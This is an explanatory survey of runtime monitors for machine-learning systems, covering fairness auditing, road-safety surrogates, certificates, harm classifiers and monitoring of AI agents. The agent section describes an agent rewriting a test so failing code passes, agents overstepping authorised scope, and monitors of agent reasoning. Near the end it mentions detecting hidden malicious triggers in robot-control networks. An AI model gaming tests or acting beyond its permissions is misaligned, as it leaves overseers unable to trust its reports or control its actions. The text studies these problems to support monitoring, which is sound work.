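An outside auditor may see each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score behind it. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents a monitor for this situation. The hidden information can make successive observations depend on each other in ways the auditor can't model, so Hoeffding's bound no longer applies.

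The method assumes that the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern. The auditor must also know an upper limit *τ* on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until the system's starting point stops mattering. Under these assumptions, even estimating the share of a single kind of observation with the 2025 version of the method takes 9*τ* times as many observations as Hoeffding's bound would, or 90 times as many if *τ* is 10. An auditor who can't look inside the system may have little basis for choosing *τ*.

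A system can look fair on average over all the sequences of outcomes it could produce, yet be unfair in each one. Henzinger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before the choice, heads and tails are equally likely, but whichever coin is picked, the sequence is heavily one-sided. They therefore define fairness by the sequence that actually occurs instead of the average over all possible sequences.

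### Writing and reading a fairness monitor

FairMon makes fairness monitors easier to build. It uses RTLola, a language for describing monitors, to which Baumeister and colleagues added operators for conditional probabilities. An engineer can write demographic parity in one line that closely resembles the formula, and the tool plots the rates and marks each violation. For COMPAS, the new operators shortened the specification of equal true positive rates from 30 lines to 13. This monitor has to check whether each person reoffended within two years of the assessment, so it can't evaluate today's predictions until two years from now.

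The conditions in these examples compare observed rates with a fixed limit, without a confidence interval, which can raise false alarms when there are few cases. If a system approves half of each group, and the monitor has 100 decisions per group, the observed gap will exceed 10 percentage points about 14% of the time. FairMon can pull early estimates towards an expected value, which reduces false alarms but requires the engineer to choose that value and its weight.

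Baumeister and colleagues also used FairMon on an EU database in which large online platforms have to explain their moderation decisions. They examined the share of Google Play Store decisions made automatically in December 2025. The share was always above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content, it often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. They suggest that the quality of moderation may depend on the language and the day of the week.

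The weekend pattern suggests that staffing may explain some of the variation. But the share of automated decisions is a surrogate for how well the platform treats speakers of each language, and it is unclear whether a higher or lower share is worse for them. Human reviewers may judge German posts more carefully than software does, or German speakers may wait longer for a decision. To find out, somebody would have to review a sample of decisions in each language.

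### When decisions change the people

Fixed probabilities are a poor assumption when a system's decisions affect the people it will assess later. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, describe a bank that satisfies equal opportunity by giving loans to eligible applicants from both groups with equal probability. If the disadvantaged group has more applicants who are likely to default, this policy may still lead to many defaults, which lower the group's average credit score and leave its members worse off than before.

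Their monitor estimates the current difference between the groups' average credit scores. It uses a *change function*, which gives the effect of each event on a group's average. For example, in a group of *N* members, a repayment that raises one person's score by one point raises the average by 1/*N*, and a default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor can therefore use an applicant's score from last month to help estimate today's average, by accounting for the changes since.

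The monitor needs no model of the bank's policy or of how borrowers behave, which makes it suitable for an outside watchdog. However, the change function has to be correct. If a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, a monitor that subtracts one point will underestimate the damage. Scores also change because of loans from other banks, which this monitor doesn't observe.

### Searching for similar people treated differently

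Individual fairness needs neither groups nor true outcomes. The fairness check in the heart-disease system created an artificial twin by changing a patient's race in the record. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, instead search for real ones among the people the system has already assessed. Their tool, Clemont, stores every past input and decision. When a new input *x* arrives and the system returns *z*, the tool looks for every past pair (*x*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) with

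*d*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) ≤ *ε* and *d*′(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > *δ*,

where *d* measures the distance between inputs and *d*′ the distance between decisions. If it finds any, the monitor raises an alarm and lists them, so a person can compare the cases.

Comparing each input with every earlier one becomes slow as the record grows. With a million past inputs of 150,000 numbers each, a single decision would take 150 billion comparisons. Clemont reduces the work by organising past inputs so that it can skip most of the distant ones, and by dividing the search among several processors. Gupta and colleagues report that it takes at most a few seconds per decision to detect violations, for networks with more than 350 million parameters and inputs of about 150,000 numbers. Inputs that large are more typical of images than of loan applications, so searching past loan applications should be much quicker.

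They also tested networks trained specifically to give similar outputs for similar inputs. These had far fewer violations than ordinary networks, but still a considerable number, so a check before deployment would not make the monitor redundant.

Once the engineer has fixed the two distances and their limits, the verdict is exact, but the distances may be poorly chosen. If the distance between applicants includes their postcodes, two people with the same income and debts may count as dissimilar because they live in different parts of town, and the monitor will never compare them. It also can't detect unfair treatment of someone who resembles no earlier applicant. Any system with a cut-off will eventually violate the rule. If a bank's cut-off is a score of 600, applicants with scores of 599 and 600 get opposite decisions. A person therefore has to decide which alarms matter.

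### Changing decisions to close the gap

Some researchers also let the monitor change decisions, and call such a component a *shield*. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get about half of the placements. The platform allows each company a share between 40% and 60%.

A simple shield intervenes only when the share is about to leave this range. For example, if company A has had 40 of the first 100 placements and the platform picks company B next, A's share would fall to 40/101, just under the 40% minimum. The shield therefore gives the placement to A. Cano and colleagues object that such a shield switches abruptly between no control and full control, and that it can keep the share at the edge of the range indefinitely.

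Their *energy shield* intervenes at random, with a probability that grows as the share *μ* moves away from a chosen value *κ*. One version uses

*ζ*(*μ*) = *α*|*μ* − *κ*|^*β*.

If A's share is above *κ*, the shield does not change placements meant for B, and it reassigns each placement meant for A to B with probability *ζ*(*μ*). If A's share is below *κ*, it does the reverse.

Suppose the platform picks A 70% of the time, with *κ* = 0.5, *α* = 4 and *β* = 2. In the long run, A's share settles where the platform's bias and the shield's corrections balance:

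*μ* = 0.7 × (1 − 4(*μ* − 0.5)²).

The solution is about 0.64. The shield changes around 6% of placements but leaves A's share outside the permitted range. A steeper function could hold the share at 0.60 by changing 10% of placements, which is the minimum for any shield because the share has to fall from 70% to 60%. Cano and colleagues developed a procedure that finds the least intrusive energy shield for a given target. They prove that this shield keeps the share within the range with high probability in the short term and brings it to the desired value in the long term. The guarantees are weaker if the platform's own bias changes over time.

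Random corrections are easier to accept for advertisements than for loans. A bank's shield would reject some applicants, or lend to others, because of earlier decisions about other people. Two identical applicants could get different answers on the same day, which violates individual fairness. Some of the extra loans might go to people who can't repay them. A shield that uses only decisions can enforce demographic parity, but it would need the true outcomes to equalise error rates.

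### Comparing alarm rates across groups

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose a fairness check that doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. Engineers could compare how often the shift detector in the heart-disease system raises an alarm for patients of different ages, genders and races. A difference in alarm rates would suggest that the system may be less accurate for one group.

The proposal makes sense when the cause of the unfairness is a lack of training data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite a study in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer did worse on skin tones that were rare in its training data. A detector might well flag such images more often. But equal alarm rates do not imply equal error rates. Suppose the detector flags 10% of patients in both groups:

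| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate among flagged patients | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate among accepted patients | 5% | 15% |
| Error rate overall | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The system makes more than twice as many errors for group B, but alarm rates do not differ between the groups. This could happen if the disease has less typical symptoms in group B while the patients' scans and records look ordinary, or if the training labels for group B were often wrong.

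Unequal alarm rates can be just as misleading. A detector with a true negative rate of 0.95 in one group and 0.85 in the other would flag 5% of patients in the first group and 15% in the second, even if no data had shifted. This could happen if the second group's hospital uses a different ultrasound machine, which changes the images slightly but not the accuracy of the diagnoses.

A difference in alarm rates can still matter in itself, because an alarm triggers a fallback. If patients from one group are sent to a clinician for manual diagnosis three times as often as other patients, they may wait longer or get better care. Either way, the monitor has introduced a difference in treatment.

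### Can monitors detect gaps in accuracy?

In the same paper, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that they know of no existing method that detects differences in correctness between groups. Taken literally, this is wrong, because equal opportunity compares how often people in each group who deserve a positive decision correctly receive one, and Henzinger and colleagues had already published a monitor that can estimate it in 2023. They credit earlier work by Albarghouthi and colleagues with pioneering the monitoring of fairness at run time. FairMon makes the same kind of comparison between groups for COMPAS.

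All these monitors need the true outcomes, however, so the claim is much more defensible for systems that run without labels. Engineers could apply a label-free estimate of accuracy, such as average thresholded confidence, to each group separately. But these estimates can be wrong by several percentage points, and the error may differ between the two groups. If the network is overconfident mainly about group B, the estimates may hide the gap that the monitor is supposed to find.

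A few labels from each group would help more. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, 200 labelled cases gave an error rate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With 200 labels in each of two groups and the same precision, engineers would know the gap between the groups' error rates to within about six points. They would detect the difference between 7.5% and 16.5% in the table, but not a difference of three points.

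More research could narrow this gap between what engineers need and what they can measure. Naveed and colleagues found in their review that work on monitoring concentrates on performance and drift, and that the methods for these are more mature than those for the responsible use of machine learning.

### When the label is also a stand-in

A fairness monitor with complete labels can still fail if the labels don't record what people care about. The best-known example is in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019), which examined software that US hospitals used to select patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care.

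Cost was a plausible choice, since sicker people generally need more care and hospitals have exact records of spending. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

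The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Comparing predicted with actual costs would therefore have revealed little wrong, however many patients were included. The problem was construct validity, because cost did not measure need equally well in both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

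Every group comparison requires the monitor to know each person's group. Many organisations don't collect this information, because the law restricts it or people prefer not to give it. Leaving it out of the training data doesn't prevent discrimination. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite research on credit-scoring systems that learned biases about gender and race although neither was included. Without a record of group membership, a bank using such a system could be unable to detect the bias.

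Analysts often estimate group membership from a *proxy*, such as a person's surname and address. Errors in these estimates can distort the measured gap between groups in either direction. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 80% of group A live in the north of the city while 80% of group B live in the south. A monitor that uses only addresses, counting everyone in the north as A and everyone in the south as B, classifies 80% of people correctly.

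| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval policy | 60% of group A, 40% of group B | 60% in the north, 40% in the south |
| True approval rates, A and B | 60% and 40% | 56% and 44% |
| True gap | 20 points | 12 points |
| Measured approval rates, north and south | 56% and 44% | 60% and 40% |
| Measured gap | 12 points | 20 points |

At Bank 1, the proxy's mistakes mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. An analyst who knows how often the proxy is right can correct for this in the same way as for a shift detector's alarm rate. Dividing the measured 12 points by 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 gives the true gap of 20 points. At Bank 2, the decisions depend on the address itself, so the proxy exaggerates the gap. The same correction would exaggerate it further, giving 33 points when the true gap is 12.

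The correction works only if, within each group, people the proxy misclassifies get loans as often as people it classifies correctly. To check this, the bank could ask a random sample of applicants to state their group and compare their approval rates with the proxy's estimates. It would then have to protect those answers. Baumeister and colleagues note that fairness monitoring often relies on sensitive personal data, and they plan to add formal privacy guarantees to FairMon.

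## Safety

Harm from moving machines is usually easy to recognise afterwards, because a crash is obvious. But a monitor that waits for crashes reacts too late to prevent harm, and crashes are too rare for engineers to learn much from them. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis*, a 2025 study of road video, calls this approach "intrinsically reactive" and counts near misses instead. Traffic researchers call such quantities surrogate measures of safety, and have used them for decades on roads where no neural networks were involved.

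### Nearness to a crash

The best-known measure is *time to collision*, the time until two road users collide if both keep moving as they are. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) credits it to a 1972 publication by Hayward. For one car following another, it is

TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front).

If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. The corresponding measure for crossing paths is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving the crossing area and the next one arriving. These two measures are the most common in *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures*, which covers 386 studies of intersections.

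Time to collision needs no training data and has a clear meaning, but it assumes that nobody brakes, accelerates or turns. If two cars are driving 5 metres apart, one behind the other, at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so there is no time to collision and a monitor based on it would not raise an alarm. If the front car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver behind brakes equally hard after one second, the cars collide about 1.3 seconds after the front car started braking. The measure also ignores how bad the crash would be. A gap of 2 metres closing at half a metre per second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds and would end in a gentle bump, but a much faster approach from further away can give the same value.

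Researchers disagree about which values are dangerous. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenarios, counts anything below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and sets the limit for a near miss at 1 second. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on a threshold except for very low values, and notes that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. It also reports that the correlation between such events and crashes varies with the context, threshold and study design. It concludes that these measures can reliably rank situations by severity but cannot reliably estimate the absolute risk of a crash. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* likewise lists predictive validity among the problems researchers must solve before traffic conflicts are of practical use.

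One way to get from near misses to crashes is *extreme value theory*, the statistics of rare, large values. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a curve to the shortest times to collision and extends it to zero, where a crash occurs. This needs no crash records, and the paper cites earlier studies in which it predicted crash frequency better than regression did. With a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, the standard curve gives

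*P*(crash | conflict) = (1 + 1.5*ξ*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* describes the spread of the values below the cut-off and *ξ* the shape of the tail. With *σ* = 0.3 and *ξ* = −0.1, about one conflict in 1,000 ends in a crash. If *ξ* is close to zero, the figure is nearly seven in 1,000, and if it is −0.2, the curve predicts no crashes at all. Engineers have to estimate *ξ* from the few most extreme events they have observed, so a prediction of this kind can be far off even when the curve fits the observed conflicts well.

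### By how much a rule holds

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Engineers can use it to write rules for a monitor to check, such as "always keep more than 5 metres from any object". Besides true or false, it gives each rule a *robustness* value, which is positive if the system keeps the rule and negative if the system breaks it.

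For the distance rule, the monitor subtracts 5 from each measurement and takes the smallest result:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Distance − 5 | 7 | 4 | **1** | 3 | 6 |

The robustness is 1 metre. If the third distance had been 4.5 metres, the robustness would have been −0.5 metres. "Eventually" takes the largest value instead of the smallest. Joining two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

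Robustness also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. In the example, the car kept the rule as long as no distance was overestimated by 1 metre or more. But robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a car that drops to 6 metres once gets the same score as one that stays at 6 metres for an hour. When a rule combines distance and speed, the monitor has to compare metres with metres per second, and the result depends on how the engineer scaled them.

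### Exact rules about a network's output

A rule in signal temporal logic is exact, but its inputs may come from a neural network. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor for a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The network failed in 31 of 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

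The detection rate of 94% is less impressive than it looks because the monitor checks the same rule that Yang and Wang used to identify failures. The two misses are more informative, because in both the network confidently classified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that the network must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. A monitor could check this only in the simulator, where the right answers are known.

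### From estimated distances to a lower bound

If a network estimates the distances, an engineer can at least measure how wrong it tends to be and subtract a safety margin. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing this margin. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, apply it to signal temporal logic as follows:

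1. Collect *K* calibration runs for which the true distances are known, for example from a simulator.
2. For each run, calculate the robustness from the network's estimates and from the true distances. The first minus the second is the overestimate.
3. Sort the overestimates from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉ in the list as the margin *C*, where *δ* is the permitted probability of error and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
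4. In use, subtract *C* from the estimated robustness.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true robustness is no lower than the estimate minus the margin. With 19 runs and *δ* = 0.1, the margin is the 18th smallest overestimate. If that is 0.8 metres and the estimated robustness is 1 metre, the lower bound is 0.2 metres and the monitor can certify that the car kept its distance. If the estimate is 0.5 metres, the bound is −0.3 metres, and the monitor can't confirm that the car kept its distance, though it may well have. With fewer than nine runs at this *δ*, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of overestimates, so the method gives no bound.

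The method works with any network, however inaccurate, because a worse network gets a larger margin. But as with prediction sets, the 90% guarantee holds only on average across all runs. If one run in ten is at night, the bound could be wrong on every night-time run.

### What shift does to the guarantee

The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues show how to relax this requirement if engineers know an upper limit *ε* on the shift between the two distributions. One measure of shift they use is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most *ε*, the probability that the bound holds falls by at most *ε*, so engineers compensate by calibrating for a higher probability.

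The main example is a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay at least 60 feet high. The random variation in its height has a standard deviation of 3 feet during calibration and 3.5 feet in use, which produces an estimated shift of 0.142. To guarantee 80%, the margin must therefore cover about 94% of the calibration errors. With 2,000 calibration runs, the margin is the 1,885th smallest overestimate instead of the 1,601st. In tests, this larger margin reached 80%, while the ordinary one fell short.

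If *ε* is at least as large as *δ*, no finite margin is enough, and even a small shift can cause this. In a second example, a robot arm picks up a box that starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre square, and the shift moves the square by one centimetre along each axis. The old and new squares share about 90% of their area, so the distance between the two distributions of starting positions is 0.0975, just under the 0.1 limit for a 90% guarantee. Zhao and colleagues ease the problem by measuring the shift in the prediction errors, which can't be larger than the shift in starting positions and may be much smaller.

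The guarantee still depends on knowing *ε*. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing errors on 800 runs from each set of conditions, which requires the true positions under the new conditions as well. An engineer with that data could calibrate on it directly. Without that data, *ε* is an assumption, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

Another approach is to simulate bad conditions in advance. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) add haze and blur to images of road signs in many combinations and measure a sign classifier's accuracy on each set. In their example, the car may drive normally if accuracy is above 70%, must slow down if it is between 40% and 70%, and must stop or hand over control if it is below 40%. They then train a second network to predict from an image which of the three levels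 applies.

Unlike a shift detector, this monitor ignores haze that doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. But every image in a set gets the same label, whether or not the classifier identified that sign correctly. The monitor therefore estimates how dangerous the conditions are. It covers only the kinds of damage that were simulated.

### One monitor for many rules

The rules for a vehicle can change from one task to the next, and calibrating a new monitor for each is slow. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built monitors that can check many rules from images without retraining. They start from seven basic quantities, such as the free space in front of the vehicle. Applying "always" and "eventually" to each quantity over five periods of up to 16 time steps gives 70 simple rules, which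 engineers can combine with "and" and "or".

The *direct* version of the monitor uses a network to estimate the robustness of all 70 simple rules from recent images. The monitor subtracts a margin from each estimate to get a lower bound, then combines the bounds by taking minimums or maximums. If all 70 lower bounds are correct, the bound for every combination is also correct, because lowering the inputs can never raise their minimum or maximum. In the *rolling* version, the network has the easier task of estimating only the seven current quantities, which the monitor then stores. But the margin has to cover the worst error at any time step in the period, so it grows as the period gets longer.

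In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, the rolling monitor needed a margin of 0.21 for a rule about the last step, while the direct monitor needed 0.33. For a rule about the last 16 steps, the rolling monitor needed 2.25 and the direct monitor needed 0.56. A standard method that divides the permitted 10% error among all the stored values needed 6.68. Hoxha and colleagues calculated a separate margin for each rule from stored errors, which requires no new data. A single margin for all rules at once would be at least as large.

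The monitors were also tested on recorded traffic from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. The images were simple overhead views drawn from the recorded positions, so the test did not include the difficulties of real camera images. The table shows results for the direct monitor on three rules that vehicles sometimes broke. The guarantee in the middle columns covers a randomly chosen moment, and the one in the last column covers every moment of a scenario.

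| Moments at which the rule held | Certified as safe | Violations wrongly certified as safe | Certified under the stricter guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The monitor met its 90% guarantee on every rule, even though it certified nearly a third of the violations of the first rule as safe. That rule was broken at only 4% of moments, so a monitor that may be wrong 10% of the time could certify every violation as safe and still meet the guarantee. Safety violations are usually rare, so an engineer needs to know the error rate among violations as well as the overall guarantee.

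Under the stricter guarantee, the monitor never certified a moment when a rule was violated. But for the second rule it certified only 4.3% of moments, although the rule held at 62% of moments. A car that slowed down whenever its monitor could not certify safety would therefore hardly move.

Hoxha and colleagues also report no false certifications for a lane-change rule that requires space in front and on both sides. By their figures, the rule held essentially all the time in the test data, so there were almost no cases that the monitor could have falsely certified.

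### Certificates that a system is safe

A *certificate function* is a mathematical argument about a system's future behavior, whereas robustness describes its behavior so far. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses one kind, the *barrier function* *B*, which assigns a number to every state the system can be in. *B* must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. A third condition, on how the system moves between states, prevents *B* from falling below zero once it is zero or higher. If all three conditions hold, the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

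For a car approaching a wall at distance *d* and speed *v*, with brakes that slow it by *a*, one such function is

*B* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*),

the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. At 20 metres, 10 metres per second and *a* = 5 metres per second squared, *B* is 10. At 15 metres per second, it is −2.5, and the car can no longer stop in time. While *B* is positive the car can do as it likes, provided that it brakes fully as soon as *B* reaches zero.

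For complicated systems, nobody can write *B* down, so engineers train a neural network to represent it and then have to prove that the network meets the conditions. For a satellite approaching another satellite, a verification program took 50 seconds to do this for a network with two layers of eight neurons, and had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16. Henzinger and colleagues use a monitor that checks the conditions at each step, as the satellite moves. It calculates a region containing every state the satellite could reach in the near future, given the limits of its thrusters, and checks only that region instead of every possible state. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the 100 milliseconds between control commands.

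The monitor finds far more violations when it looks further ahead. With the network that the verification program had failed to check, it found violations in 5 of 323 test runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead gives more time to react, but it also expands the region being checked to include states that the satellite will never visit. An alarm therefore means that the proof fails somewhere nearby, not that a collision is likely. The certificate is also a surrogate. If it is valid, the system is safe, but the system can also be safe when the certificate is invalid.

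The calculation relies on a model of how the satellite moves, and a real system can behave differently from its model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) checks for such differences while the system runs. It studies systems that involve chance, where the certificate has to decrease only on average. In one example, a robot at each step either moves 0.01 units towards its target or slips back by the same amount. The certificate is the distance to the target, and it is valid if the robot slips at most a quarter of the time.

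A single slip proves nothing, so the monitor makes imaginary bets that the robot will slip. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each step by

1 + *λW*,

where *W* is 3/4 after a slip and −1/4 after a step forward, and the stake *λ* is between 0 and 1. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average gain is zero. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so an alarm at that level limits false alarms to 5% however long the monitor runs. This is a sequential test like those for falling accuracy.

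With a stake of 0.5, a robot that slips half the time triggers an alarm after about 32 steps. One that slips 30% of the time takes around 470 steps to detect, even with the best possible stake. Giacobbe and colleagues also found small violations difficult to detect in their experiments. When they weakened a controller by 20%, the monitor detected the change in all 50 runs. When they weakened it by 5%, the certificate was invalid throughout, but each of three betting strategies detected this in fewer than half the runs.

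The choice of strategy matters most when the certificate fails only in some states. For a building that lost 8% more heat than its model assumed, a strategy that gave more weight to past observations from similar states detected the failure in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Strategies that weighted all observations equally or favoured recent ones never detected it. In two water tanks with occasional bursts of extra inflow, even the first strategy detected no failure when the bursts were infrequent, so the absence of an alarm does not confirm that the certificate is valid.

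### Harm in text

No sensor measures how harmful a text is. Companies that offer language models define harm in a written *policy*, which lists forbidden kinds of content and exceptions to them. To monitor compliance, engineers usually train a *harm classifier*:

1. They collect messages and answers, including many that come close to breaking the policy.
2. People called annotators read the policy and label each text as a violation or as acceptable.
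3. A network learns to predict the labels and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each new text.
4. The engineers choose a threshold, and the monitor blocks or reports texts that score above it.

A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that annotators applying this policy would label about nine in ten such texts as violations, not that the text has a 90% chance of hurting somebody. The score is a surrogate for the annotators' judgement, which is a surrogate for the policy, which is a surrogate for harm, and each surrogate can be inaccurate. An answer about the largest safe dose of a painkiller helps a nurse but could endanger somebody in a crisis, and the text may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. Harm is partly unobservable as well as contested.

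Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Suppose three annotators label each text and the majority decides. If 60% of all annotators would call a certain text harmful, a panel of three will do so about 65% of the time:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Even a classifier that always chooses the more common opinion would match the panel's label on only 65% of such texts. If a fifth of the test set is like this and everyone agrees about the rest, the highest expected accuracy is about 93%. Differences between two classifiers that both score close to that limit may reflect the annotators more than the classifiers.

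Engineers can reduce this problem by training on the share of annotators who object instead of the majority's verdict, so a score of 0.6 shows that people disagree. But some annotators disagree because they know something the others don't. If only one annotator in ten knows that a phrase is an insult in their community, the phrase gets a score of about 0.1, even though that annotator understood it. Neither clearer instructions nor a larger panel from the same population helps with this.

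### New policies and other languages

A vehicle monitor can handle a new rule if the rule combines quantities the monitor already estimates, but a new harm policy may introduce a distinction that a text classifier has never learned. For example, a company's classifier might catch 90 of 100 violations in a test set of 1,000 texts and wrongly flag 2% of the others. The company then forbids advice on doses of medicine, which turns 50 previously acceptable texts into violations. If the classifier's scores stay the same and it flags 2% of these 50 texts, it now catches 91 of 150 violations, and its true positive rate drops from 90% to 61%.

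Some classifiers are language models that read the policy together with the text, so engineers can change the policy without training a new network. But people still have to label examples under the new policy to measure how well the model applies it, and the old labels are useful only where the two policies agree.

Moving to another language raises a similar problem. The policy stays the same, but the classifier may have learned from few examples in that language, and a threshold chosen on English scores may be too high or too low. An overall error rate can hide this. If 95% of violations are in English and the classifier catches 90% of those but only half of the rest, it still catches 88% overall. Engineers therefore need labelled texts and annotators who understand local expressions for every language the system serves. Translating an English test set is cheaper, but it leaves out insults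 and threats that exist only in the other language.

### Staying within the authorised scope

An *agent* is a language model that can act, for example by running programs, changing files or sending messages. It may cause harm through what it does rather than what it writes, and each action can look harmless by itself. A common requirement is that the agent stays within its *authorised scope*, meaning it does only what the people in charge have allowed.

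Part of this requirement is exact. If an agent may change files only in one folder, a monitor can check that each file it changes is in that folder, much as Java checks an array index. Permissions like these are a partial specification, because they can't cover everything a person means by an instruction. For example, an agent asked to repair a program that fails a test might rewrite the test so that the program passes. The agent may have changed only files it was allowed to change, but it has not done what the person asked. Forbidding changes to the test would also prevent the agent from correcting a test that was wrong.

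Engineers need surrogates for the rest. They can count attempts to use off-limits tools or accounts, or use a second language model to assess from the record of actions whether each one served the task. Some also monitor the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. A count of forbidden attempts is precise but misses overreach with permitted tools. The second model can consider the purpose of an action, but it has to infer what the person would have approved, and two people may approve different things.

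Before a release, engineers can run an agent on many test tasks and measure how often it leaves its scope. If it never does so in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about 10,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. The test tasks also have to resemble the ones users will give the agent, which nobody fully knows in advance.

A company may nevertheless rely on such tests to decide whether to release a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could not observe how the model would behave with the public, so it had to use the model's behaviour in the tests as a surrogate. If the tests exaggerated the problem, OpenAI only delayed a usable product, but if they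 had missed it, people would have been affected before there was reliable evidence of it.

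## Turning a surrogate into a verdict and an action

A company that measures how often an agent leaves its authorised scope still has to decide what rate is too high for a release. Every surrogate raises this problem, because a distance or an entropy is a matter of degree, while a fallback either starts or doesn't. A monitor compares the surrogate with a threshold to determine whether the fallback starts. The rule for an array index supplies this threshold, but somebody has to choose one for a neural network.

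### Choosing a threshold

Engineers usually choose the threshold with calibration data, labelled cases that they have set aside for this purpose. They compute the surrogate for each case, sort the values, and count how many wrong and how many correct predictions a threshold at each position would flag. Then they pick the position that scores best on some measure of success. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration predictions are wrong, and an engineer considers three thresholds:

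| Threshold | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.59 | **0.85** |
| High | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | **0.67** | 0.77 |

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the *g-mean* is √(TPR · TNR), the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates. F1 is highest at the high threshold and the g-mean at the medium one. An engineer who instead weighs the harm from each kind of mistake would choose the low threshold if a missed error is more than 12 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the high one if it is less than 3.6 times as harmful. All three rows describe the same monitor, so the choice of threshold depends on which mistakes the engineer wants to avoid.

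Engineers who have no examples of failure can set the threshold from normal operation alone. *TMT* (2026), a method for detecting hidden malicious triggers in networks that control robots, does this for one of its two scores. It records the highest score in each normal run, finds the value that 99% of these maxima stay below, and adds a margin based on how much the maxima vary. Using the maximum makes sense because a single high score raises an alarm. Setting the threshold this way controls the number of false alarms, but does not indicate how many attacks will score above it.

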